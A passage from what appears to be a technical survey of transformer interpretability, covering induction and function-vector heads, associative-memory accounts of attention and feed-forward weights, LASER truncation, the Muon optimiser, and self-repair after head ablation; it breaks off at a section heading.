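The older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different result. Induction heads affected it more than function-vector heads did in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The groups' different measures therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. In the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, neither kind of head affected the older measure much more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small attention-only models.

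*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance (on tasks demonstrated by a few examples) more than removing induction heads did. But over a 4,096-token context, the harm from removing induction heads kept growing, while the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. Induction heads seem to remain useful for predicting text far into a long document, even when they contribute little to learning a task from examples.

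Induction heads may also help function-vector heads to develop. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time the induction heads emerged. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model cannot test this, so they suggest removing induction heads during training instead.

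### Copying tokens and copying words

Even for copying, larger models have more than one kind of induction head. In the two-layer model, each character was a single token, but a real tokeniser often splits a word into pieces, such as "window", "p" and "ane". A model can copy such a word one piece at a time or as a whole.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for both kinds of copying in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used activation patching to see which heads made the next random token more likely, and which raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced its first. A head that does the latter must carry information about more than the next token. When the heads were ranked by each effect, the two rankings had little overlap.

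Token-level and concept-level heads also differed in their attention patterns. Token-level heads mostly attend to the next token to be copied, as in the small-model account. Concept-level heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word. Some heads show both patterns to some degree.

Ablation showed that the two kinds of head have different functions. Without the top concept-level heads, the models got worse at giving translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense tokens. Without the top token-level heads, they failed to copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. They could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either kind of head was enough. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.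 Llama-3-8b, after the same treatment, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. Removing the token-level heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

The associative-memory account is easier to apply to token-level heads, since each one could in principle match a token with a relabelled copy of that token. Concept-level heads have to work with vectors that earlier layers have built from several tokens. Researchers would need to know those vectors before they could write down the pairs that the heads' matrices should store.

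### Positions and long contexts

The account of the two-layer model also depends on how the model represents position. When each position had its own vector, the first key-query matrix stored the pairs for early positions more strongly than those for late ones. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* shows that after one idealised gradient step, the strength of the pair for position t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In an experiment with sequences of 256 tokens, the trained matrix failed to recall most of the pairs beyond position 128.

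A model with such a gap can miss a pattern that first appears late in the text. Large language models don't appear to have this problem, so the paper also analyses a two-layer model with relative positions, where a vector marks how far back a token is from the current one. Let r₋₁ be the vector for one step back and e_k the embedding of token k. The first key-query matrix can then be

W_K¹ = Σₖ r₋₁ eₖᵀ

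which pairs every trigger token with the same output, "one step back". The position in the sequence no longer matters. In the experiment, this matrix stored over 90% of the desired pairs. The drawback is that the head may fail to attend to the previous token when the current token was absent from training, because the matrix has no pair for it. A head based on absolute positions doesn't have that weakness.

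A longer context can also contain conflicting patterns, such as "a b" in one place and "a c" in another. With strong enough associations in the attention matrices, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* derives the following approximate logit for token v after a trigger q:

ξ_v ≈ log π(v|q) + τ · f(v) / Σᵤ f(u)

Here π(v|q) is the frequency with which v follows q in the training data, f(v) counts how often v has followed q in the current context, and τ is the strength of the second head's output matrix. (The formula leaves out a small correction for a trigger at the start.) Suppose c follows "a" half the time in training and b only 1%, but b follows every earlier "a" in this context. The logits are about −0.7 for c and −4.6 + τ for b, so the model predicts b only if τ is greater than about 3.9.

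The formula implies that the proportions of the continuations matter but their positions don't. Tests on a two-layer model, using pairs of countries and capitals, broadly supported this. When two continuations competed, the model predicted one more often as it became more common in the prompt, though it sometimes predicted a word from its training data instead. The paper says its findings may not apply to large language models, which have many more layers and use other circuits for in-context learning.

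### Which pairs do the key-query matrices store?

Absolute and relative positions can produce the same attention pattern from different stored pairs. Induction heads can also work in more than one way. In GPT-2, a family of models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

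| Head and mechanism | What its key-query matrix receives from the current position | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, absolute positions | The current position | The position before it |
| Previous-token head, relative positions | The current token | The marker for one step back |
| Induction head in the two-layer model | The current token | A relabelled copy of the same token |
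| Induction head using pointer arithmetic | The position of an earlier copy of the token | The position after that copy |

Both versions of the induction head pass the behavioural test on repeated random tokens. But a head that uses pointer arithmetic would score low on a recall probe for pairs of tokens and their relabelled copies, even though it could also be an associative memory, one that stores positions. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained cannot use pointer arithmetic, because they don't add position vectors to the residual stream.

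Some analyses start from the weights. Elhage and colleagues worked out how an induction head operates in a two-layer attention-only model, and Olsson and colleagues report doing the same for others. They multiplied a head's matrices by the embeddings to get a table of how strongly each token affects every other token, then checked whether the table's eigenvalues were mostly positive. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive ones imply that tokens, on average, match or promote themselves.

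That is a weaker test than a recall probe, which requires each token's own partner to score highest. If every token promoted all tokens equally, the table would have no negative eigenvalues, but the probe's score would be at chance. Olsson and colleagues also say they could not fully work out induction heads in models with feed-forward layers, which include all their large models.

The experiments described above on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models identify heads by where they attend or by how an intervention changes the output. They do not test whether an induction head's key-query matrix stores the pairs that the small-model theory predicts. The results are compatible with that theory, but also with other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour.

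A direct test would take the vector that a previous-token head writes for each token and check whether the induction head's key-query matrix matches it to the same token at the current position. With the 65,536-token vocabulary that Olsson and colleagues used, guessing would succeed once in 65,536 tries, so even a modest score would be hard to attribute to chance. A low score could mean that the head uses different pairs, or that it stores the predicted pairs for vectors that earlier layers have altered, in which case the raw token embeddings would be the wrong inputs.

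## Do feed-forward and attention layers divide the work in pretrained models as they do in small ones?

In the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, the feed-forward matrix stored which character usually follows which, and the attention heads copied characters from earlier in the sequence. Pretrained models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters show signs of a similar division. Cutting down one well-chosen feed-forward matrix can make these models less likely to predict a common word such as "the" and more likely to give the answer the prompt calls for. But the best matrix to cut down differs between tasks and models, and attention weights may store associations too.

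### A common wrong answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where two kinds of prediction compete. In their terms, a distributional association depends only on the last token, as when "to" suggests "the", while in-context reasoning depends on several tokens, which may be far apart. After "John gave a book to", "the" is a natural choice, but "Mary" may be better if that name appeared earlier in the text.

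Their synthetic task adds one character, the noise token, to the 65 that Bietti and colleagues used. The sequence's own output character follows the trigger half of the time, and the noise token follows it the other half. The model needs an induction head to predict the output character, but it can predict the noise token from a single stored association with the trigger, because the noise token is always the same.

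Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 256 on this task, with frozen random embeddings and a non-linear feed-forward layer after each attention head. Within about five steps, the model gave the noise token almost all the probability. It then slowly learned the induction head, and the noise token's probability fell to about 0.5, the correct value for this data. Removing the second feed-forward layer from the trained model raised the probability of the correct output character to about 0.98.

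The second attention head had learned to skip the noise token. It attended to the correct characters that followed earlier triggers, and hardly at all to noise tokens in the same position. In the notation used for the two-layer model, a key-query matrix of this form would produce that pattern:

W_K² = (R₁e_q − c e_n) e_qᵀ

Here q is the trigger, n the noise token and c a positive number. A position after a trigger scores 1 if it holds an ordinary character and 1 − c if it holds the noise token.

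The evidence about the feed-forward layer is less clear. Chen and colleagues fed it the embedding of each character in turn and compared each result with the output vectors. The noise token scored high for every input, not only for the trigger. The training loss counted only predictions made at a trigger, so it did not penalize high noise scores for other inputs. The layer may therefore have learned to raise the noise token's score whatever the input, which is simpler than storing a pair.

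Even in a two-layer model, a small change in architecture can also change which layer holds the unwanted association. When both feed-forward layers were non-linear, removing the second helped, while removing the first made the model predict the noise token with high probability. When the first was non-linear and the second was linear, removing either helped, and removing the first helped more.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns it first

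To explain the order of learning, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention head and one linear feed-forward matrix. All weights start at zero, the embeddings are orthonormal, and ordinary characters are equally common.

The feed-forward matrix acts on the current position, which always holds the trigger when the model makes its prediction. With 66 possible characters, every predicted probability starts at 1/66. The first gradient step changes the matrix's association between the trigger and each character k in proportion to the true probability of k minus the predicted one. This difference is 0.5 − 1/66, or about 0.48, for the noise token and 0.5/65 − 1/66, or about −0.007, for each ordinary character, so one step puts the noise token far ahead.

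The value matrix receives a much weaker signal. Attention is uniform at the start of training, so the matrix's input is an average over the whole sequence, and any one character makes up only about 1/65 of it. This shrinks the signal for the noise token to about 0.5/65, or 0.008. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sequences, and the sampling error can easily exceed such a small signal. To learn the noise token reliably, the value matrix needs a number of sequences roughly proportional to the vocabulary size, while the number the feed-forward matrix needs grows only with the logarithm of that size.

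Once the feed-forward matrix accounts for the noise token, the remaining errors mostly concern the output character. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, one further step makes the key-query matrix favour positions after a trigger and, among these, positions without the noise token. Their more detailed derivation of the second preference relies on the noise token being rarer in the data than the other characters, and they note that a more common noise token would reverse the result. Since "the" is one of the most common words in English, this part of the explanation doesn't apply directly to natural text.

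### When there is no feed-forward layer

A model without feed-forward layers can still learn both predictions, but its attention weights then have to store them. Chen and colleagues explain how one value matrix can do so by using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

The vectors aᵢ are orthonormal, and so are the bᵢ, but they need not be token embeddings. Each singular value sᵢ gives the strength of its term. The decomposition is useful here because it separates the strong parts of a matrix from the weak ones.

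Take two inputs, each with its own correct answer 70% of the time and the noise token 30% of the time. Suppose all embeddings are orthonormal and training starts from zero. At a late point in training, the scores for either input could look like this:

| | Correct answer | Other input's answer | Noise token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, scores | 3.4 | −6.0 | 2.6 |
| Full matrix, probabilities | 70% | 0% | 30% |
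| Strongest term only, scores | 4.7 | −4.7 | 0 |
| Strongest term only, probabilities | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The matrix has two terms. The one with singular value 9.4 responds to the difference between the inputs, and the one with singular value 4.5 responds to both inputs in the same way. The noise token gets the same score for both inputs, so its score comes entirely from the weaker term. Dropping that term almost removes the noise token from the predictions, even though the matrix was never trained on clean data.

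Chen and colleagues prove this for two inputs and noise levels between 20% and 40%. Truncation helps here because the shared term is the weaker one, but whether it is weaker depends on the data and the embeddings. In their two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, truncating the value weights of the first head improved the predictions only slightly, and keeping too few terms ruined them. Still, the theory shows that attention weights can store the common answer. The full model divides the work because the feed-forward layer learns that answer sooner.

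### Removing the weak parts of a pretrained matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra had already applied this kind of truncation to pretrained models in 2023. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), picks one weight matrix, keeps only the top fraction ρ of its singular values, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues report that it improved performance on several reasoning benchmarks when applied to feed-forward matrices in fairly late layers. In many of the cases it corrected, the full model had predicted a generic word.

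In one example, Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, the prompt "Madrid is located in". They truncated the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer to 1.25% of its rank. The last column below shows the probabilities calculated as if the truncation had only lowered those of "the" and "a", with all other words sharing the freed probability in proportion.

| Next word | Full model | After LASER | If only "the" and "a" had changed |
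|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.18 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.05 |

The loss of the generic words is enough to explain the rise of "southern" and "northern", but it explains less than half of the rise of "Spain". The removed part of the matrix must therefore have held "Spain" back relative to other words, as well as promoting common words.

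The full model did retrieve the fact. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", so truncation mainly changed which word came first. When the prompt ends in "the country of", the full model predicts "Spain" immediately.

Chen and colleagues count this example as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But "Spain" does not occur in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. Experiments that edit facts in other feed-forward layers suggest that those layers may well supply it. The Madrid example is thus evidence that a late feed-forward matrix favours generic words over a stored fact, but not that feed-forward layers in general store generic words while attention handles everything else.

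Sentences about two people test the division more directly, because the right answer is a name in the prompt. In Pythia-1B after 14,000 training steps, the correct name was on average 2.3 times as likely as "the" across 100 such sentences. LASER raised the ratio to 12.3. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, gave "Mary", "them", "the" and "John" as its top four predictions for one such sentence. Truncating the feed-forward input matrix in layer 9, 10 or 11 of its 12 layers lowered the probability of the generic words "them" and "the" over a wide range of ρ.

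In each case, Chen and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best:

| Model | Task | Truncated feed-forward layer | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22 of 24 | 2% |
| Pythia-1B | Names | 11 of 16 | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1B | Facts | 16 of 16 | 1.25% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Facts | 24 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Facts | 32 of 32 | 4% |

The best layer for facts was always the last one, which suggests some regularity. For names, it was a middle layer in one model and a late layer in the other. Because the matrices were found by searching, the results show that each of these models has at least one feed-forward matrix that favours generic words, but not that its feed-forward layers generally do. The search also covered the type of matrix, and the best ones were feed-forward, which somewhat supports the proposed division.

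### The order of learning, and a harder test

Pythia's saved checkpoints show that it also learned the generic answer first. In the name task, Pythia-1B predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000, and began to favor the correct name only after about step 2,000. By about step 10, models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all ranked "the" among the most likely words after a preposition.

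This is the same order as in the small model, but it is weak evidence for the same cause. A model that had learned only how common each word is would also rank "the" highly, whatever word came before it. The name task needs several attention heads working together, so we would expect the delay under any account in which models learn simple patterns before complex ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried LASER on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The models saw one to eight worked examples before each problem. The Phi-3 model in this test has 32 layers, and the two Llama models have 8 billion parameters each.

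| Accuracy without → with LASER (%) | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may promote reasoning from context by removing misleading associations. The results with more examples fit this poorly, because if truncation helped a model use its context, it should not start to hurt performance when the context contains more to learn from. Most of the gains are only about one percentage point, apart from Phi-3 with one example. The researchers present their theory as an initial account of simple settings and leave open how it extends to tasks where the two kinds of prediction interact in more complex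 ways.

### Which matrices gain from a different optimiser?

Truncation tests a finished model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared the same kinds of matrix during training, by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each number in a matrix separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the matrix as a whole. It decomposes the gradient G into singular terms and sets every non-zero singular value to 1:

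G = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ becomes O = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

It then subtracts a small multiple of O from the weights. (In practice, Muon works with a running sum of gradients and only approximates the decomposition.)

Muon suits an associative memory because the memory's gradient is a weighted sum of outer products. If there are many facts with orthonormal embeddings, the gradient's singular values at the start of training roughly equal the facts' frequencies. If one fact makes up 10% of the examples and another 0.1%, an ordinary gradient step strengthens the common fact about 100 times as much as the rare one, whereas Muon strengthens both about equally.

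How evenly Adam learns common and rare facts depends on the embeddings. If each fact has its own entries in the matrix, rescaling every entry treats rare facts the same as common ones. But several facts usually share an entry. If a common fact pushes an entry up by 0.1 and a rare one pushes it down by 0.001, an update based on the sign of the total moves the entry up, which is the wrong direction for the rare fact. Wang and colleagues prove that with a simplified Adam, some orthonormal embeddings lead to balanced learning and others to large differences between facts. They also prove that with Muon without momentum, learning stays nearly balanced for all orthonormal embeddings.

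They then trained a language model with 160 million parameters on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. These are the losses on held-out text after 10,000 steps, for the version with standard feed-forward layers:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.924 | 0% |
| Key-query weights | 3.893 | 9% |
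| Value-output weights | 3.764 | 45% |
| Feed-forward input matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Feed-forward output matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value-output and feed-forward weights | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these (Muon throughout) | 3.565 | 100% |

With the full gain of 0.359, the model typically gives the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability. Almost all of this gain comes from the value-output and feed-forward weights. Parameter count cannot explain why the key-query weights matter so little, since there are just as many value-output weights. A second version of the model, with an extra gate matrix in its feed-forward layers, gave nearly the same shares for the main comparisons.

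The loss curves of a model with 0.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Using Muon on only the value-output and feed-forward weights gave almost the same loss as using it throughout the model, while using it on only the key-query weights gave barely lower loss than Adam.

The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about invented people, such as where they were born and which company they worked for. The most common of the 32,768 people had 196,608 training samples, and each of the 16,384 rarest had six. The model learned the common people almost perfectly whether it was trained with Muon or Adam, but it learned the rare ones much better with Muon. Using Muon only for the value-output and feed-forward weights kept most of this advantage, while using it only for the key-query weights helped to a limited extent.

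### Do those matrices store outer products of facts?

Wang and colleagues infer that Muon works well because its update matches the outer-product structure of associative memories. The rare-people experiment supports part of this inference by testing the prediction that Muon helps most with rare facts. But the experiments only show which matrices benefit from Muon, not which pairs those matrices store.

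The key-query weights are a problem for this inference. Wang and colleagues don't count them as part of the model's associative memory, so they expect Muon to bring little benefit there. In the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, however, both key-query matrices were associative memories, and the recall probes found the expected pairs in them. If storing outer products were enough for a matrix to benefit from Muon, the key-query weights should have benefited too.

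The two results could both hold, because the pairs that attention uses may be less unequal in frequency than facts are, or because the language model's key-query weights may not store such pairs at all. The experimental set-up may also matter. Wang and colleagues normalised every query and key, which keeps attention scores moderate. They ran this experiment partly to check whether runaway attention scores had distorted the comparison, and found no runaway scores. But normalisation also makes the scores independent of the length of each query and key, which might leave the optimiser less to improve.

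Wang and colleagues' second line of evidence is that Muon gives the value-output and feed-forward matrices more even singular values than Adam does, as balanced learning would require. But Muon also made the key-query matrices' singular values more even, and using it on those matrices barely improved the loss. More even singular values therefore don't show that a matrix benefits from Muon, let alone that it stores facts.

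Other explanations of Muon's advantage don't involve memory. One is that Muon follows the direction of steepest descent when step size is measured by the largest singular value. Another is that Muon corrects for gradients that are much larger in some directions than in others. Wang and colleagues object that the first doesn't by itself explain why Muon should beat Adam. The second is compatible with their account, but the correction would apply to any matrix with such gradients, whatever it stored.

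Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, developed the theory further and tested whether Muon is faster than plain gradient descent only because its steps stay large when the gradient becomes small. In simulations of a linear memory, gradient descent with steps of fixed size learned faster than the ordinary version, but was still slower and less balanced than Muon. Li and colleagues also showed that an Adam-like rule could match Muon if it worked in the coordinates of the stored facts. A real optimiser doesn't have access to those coordinates, and Muon's advantage in their model is that it doesn't need them.

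They go on to derive a scaling law, which relates the loss to the length of training T. Suppose groups of facts have frequencies proportional to i^(−β), where i is the rank of the group and β is greater than 1. With noisy answers, the loss above the achievable minimum then falls as follows:

Gradient descent: no faster than T^(−(1 − 1/β))

Muon: at least as fast as T^(−2), apart from logarithmic factors

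If β is 2, training ten times as long would reduce this excess loss about 100-fold with Muon, but only about threefold at best with gradient descent. As predicted, the loss of a language model with about 100 million parameters fell more steeply with the amount of data under Muon than under stochastic gradient descent. But this test did not include Adam, the optimiser that Muon would replace, and did not separate one kind of matrix from another.

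Li and colleagues also trained a small non-transformer network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. The network learned in a more balanced way with Muon than with plain gradient descent. They take this as support for their theory beyond its original assumptions. It also means that balanced learning under Muon is not specific to models that store facts about words. They list the gap between a linear memory and practical language-model training as one of their limitations.

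Wang and colleagues tested the theory's assumption that vectors for different facts are nearly orthogonal in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. They collected feed-forward activations and outputs for 3,000 facts and measured the angles between the vectors for different facts. At five layers, the average angle was close to 90 degrees. However, this average does not rule out strong overlap between the pairs that matter most, such as two facts about neighbouring countries.

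### Facts in attention, and attention that selects facts

The gains from using Muon on value-output weights are consistent with attention layers storing some facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows by explicit construction that either attention weights or feed-forward weights can store facts. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found signs of factual knowledge in both attention and feed-forward layers.

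Their own experiments are about how attention can select a fact that a feed-forward layer stores. In the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model has to work out from stored facts that the relation is nationality, and then retrieve Curie's. This task doesn't belong clearly to either side of the division, because the context determines which stored fact to use.

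Huang and colleagues use a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer stores triplets of subject, relation and answer, and returns the third part when given any two. Attention has to combine the four tokens in the examples, two people and two countries, into one vector for this layer. A plain sum of their embeddings does not record which person goes with which country, so the layer cannot distinguish the correct relation from one that pairs Einstein with England and Newton with Germany.

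The trained model solves this by attending more to one example than to the other, with equal weights inside each example. Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights on the first person and country, and v₃ and v₄ those on the second. The correct relation's advantage over the swapped one is proportional to

(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄)

The advantage is zero when the weights are 0.25 each. When they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, it is proportional to 0.09, and the model can identify the relation. In the experiments, the model often learned to do this from as few as eight training sequences, but it was helped by also being shown the correct relation as an intermediate answer during training.

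None of this tests a pretrained language model. In the proofs, Huang and colleagues build the feed-forward memory by hand and keep it fixed, so the model's design assigns the facts to that layer. In their experiments with what they call a pretrained feed-forward layer, the pretraining data were synthetic triplets with 8 subjects, 8 answers and 64 or 512 relations. The same attention pattern appeared there, so it doesn't depend on the hand-built memory. They leave pretrained transformers in general to future work.

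## Why does one mechanism spread over many heads and layers?

In the simplified two-layer model, each layer had one head, so only one head could do each job. Bietti and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer. One first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

The evidence for this is a set of attention maps, which show where each head attended but not which pairs its matrices stored. They still show a loss of identifiability, meaning the model's behaviour and training no longer determine which component performs which function. The head that performs a given function can also vary between training runs, as it did in the smallest Pythia models.

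### Many splits, one behaviour

The heads of a layer add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose two heads have value-output matrices W₁ and W₂ and give each position s the same attention weight a_s. Their joint output is

Σₛ aₛW₁xₛ + Σₛ aₛW₂xₛ = Σₛ aₛ(W₁ + W₂)xₛ

The rest of the model receives only this sum. Adding some matrix M to W₁ and subtracting it from W₂ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. (The thin factors inside a real head rule out some choices of M, but not all.)

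Take a single association, and suppose that the two heads together must give the right token a score of 1:

| Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 | Total | Left after ablating head 1 | Left after ablating head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The four models behave identically until someone ablates a head. A researcher who ablated head 1 would conclude that it held all, half, nine tenths, or more than all of the association, depending on the model. Each answer is correct for its model, but the task does not determine any of them. In the last model, removing head 2 raises the correct token's score, although head 2 is part of the mechanism.

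A recall probe on one head can also mislead because it checks only which output vector scores highest. A head that stores every pair at a tenth of full strength can pass as easily as one that stores them at nine tenths, while a head that stores them at −0.4 times full strength fails because it gives the right answers the lowest scores. Probing W₁ + W₂ would give the same result for all four models. When heads share a function, a claim about what the group stores is safer than a claim about one head, though the researcher still has to find out which heads belong to the group.

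Probing only the sum of the heads' matrices is appropriate if the heads have the same attention weights. If their attention weights differ, moving M from head 2 to head 1 changes the output by Σₛ (a₁ₛ − a₂ₛ)Mxₛ. Testing on text where the heads attend to different positions can therefore narrow down how the sum is split between them.

### Is one head too small?

A head's value-output matrix is the product of two thin matrices that share an inner dimension d′, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can write) is at most d′. If a model of width 128 divides its dimensions equally among four heads, d′ is 32. Storing the 65 pairs of the simplified model's W_O² exactly, with orthonormal vectors, takes rank 65, so it would require at least three such heads.

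A memory doesn't have to be exact, though, as long as the right output scores highest. Bietti and colleagues show how a thin product can approximate the full memory Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Start with two random matrices, U₀ of size d × d′ and V₀ of size d′ × d, and add a term to each for every pair:

U = U₀ + Σᵢ yᵢ(V₀xᵢ)ᵀ

V = V₀ + Σᵢ (U₀ᵀyᵢ)xᵢᵀ

The memory is the product UV, multiplied by d/(2d′). U and V resemble what one gradient step on each would produce. Their product expands into four terms. After scaling, two of the terms each add about 0.5 to the score of a correct input-output pair and about 0 to any other, while the remaining two are close to 0 for all pairs. A correct pair therefore scores about 1. So the product stores the same pairs as the full matrix if d and d′ are large enough for the vectors to stay nearly orthogonal after the random matrices compress them.

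This means that low rank alone doesn't force a mechanism to spread, but it does make a single head noisier. For N pairs of random vectors, the error that the compression adds to a wrong answer's score has a typical size, relative to the right answer's score, of about

(1 + N/(2d)) / √d′

This is 0.22 with 65 pairs, a width of 128 and an inner dimension of 32, so the right answer would usually have the highest score. It is 0.63 with 50,000 pairs, a width of 4,096 and an inner dimension of 128, which are realistic sizes for a large model. The highest of 50,000 wrong scores would then almost certainly exceed the right one.

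Several heads can reduce this error by sharing the memory. If they start from independent random matrices and each stores all the pairs at a fraction of the strength, their errors partly cancel. With 32 heads, the error falls from 0.63 to 0.11. A large model could therefore gain from spreading a big memory over many heads, though a small model wouldn't gain in this way. But the estimate is for these hand-built factors, and trained ones may be less noisy.

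### How training settles on a split

Neither the task nor the initial gradient favours one head of a layer over another. Before training, attention is nearly uniform, so every second-layer head receives the same average of the sequence. The argument that Bietti and colleagues use for a single head then implies that the first gradient step on each head's output matrix would pair each character's output vector with that head's own relabelled copy of the character, so all the heads would start to learn the same pairs.

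Two heads with identical weights would receive equal gradients and stay identical. Random starting values prevent this, and small differences may grow. In the three-step proof for the two-layer model, the gradient on the second key-query matrix is proportional to the strength of the associations already in the output matrix. If the same holds with several heads, a head whose output matrix has slightly stronger associations also learns faster where to attend. The random seed could then determine which head does most of the job. Bietti and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they don't say why one head did most of the previous-token job while multiple heads shared the induction job.

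Once the heads together give the right predictions, the errors that drive the gradient are small, so the gradient does little to change how the heads split the score. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, still has some effect on the split. It penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a head produces its score as a product of two weights, p and q, the smallest penalty for a score of s is 2|s|, which it reaches when p and q are equally large. The total penalty is therefore 2 for each of the first three rows of the table and 3.6 for the last row. Weight decay discourages heads from cancelling each other, but its penalty is the same whether one head produces the whole score or two heads share it.

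### Several features in one component

So far, this section has covered how heads divide one job. In a language model, each component also takes part in many jobs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea to 1986 work by Hinton and others on concepts distributed over many units of a network.

The modern version is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. A feature is something the model represents, such as "this text is in French". For example, if each token has a random unit vector in a space of 128 dimensions, a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.09. Deleting one coordinate slightly changes every token's vector, typically removing less than 1% of its squared length. No coordinate stands for a single token, and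 the tokens remain easy to tell apart because their vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Superposition makes a mechanism hard to locate even within a single matrix. A weight may matter a little to hundreds of associations, so its value is a compromise between them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary transformers, where one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A researcher who explains what a weight does on one kind of text may have explained only one of its functions.

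### Later components that compensate

In the two-head example, the remaining head behaved the same after the ablation as before. In pretrained models, later components often change their output when an earlier one is missing. This is called self-repair, and it makes the ablated component look less important than it was.

A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in that logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

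Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), on the task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. The 2022 paper *Interpretability in the Wild* described heads called name movers, which copy the name into the answer, and backup heads in later layers, which take over when the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backup heads also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They therefore seem to be ordinary name movers that are usually inactive because earlier heads have already copied the name.

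Certain negative heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the earlier heads are ablated, the negative heads lower it less, which offsets part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that after three name movers were ablated, two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, and that the backup heads worked by a different mechanism. So even on one simple task in a small pretrained model, at least two mechanisms hide the effect of an ablation.

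The effect also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model and ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, ablating layer 18 or another influential attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Across the full set of prompts, an ablation usually reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct effect.

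Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which makes backups useful. It can't explain the spread in McGrath and colleagues' model, however, because they trained that model without dropout.

### How much do models repair?

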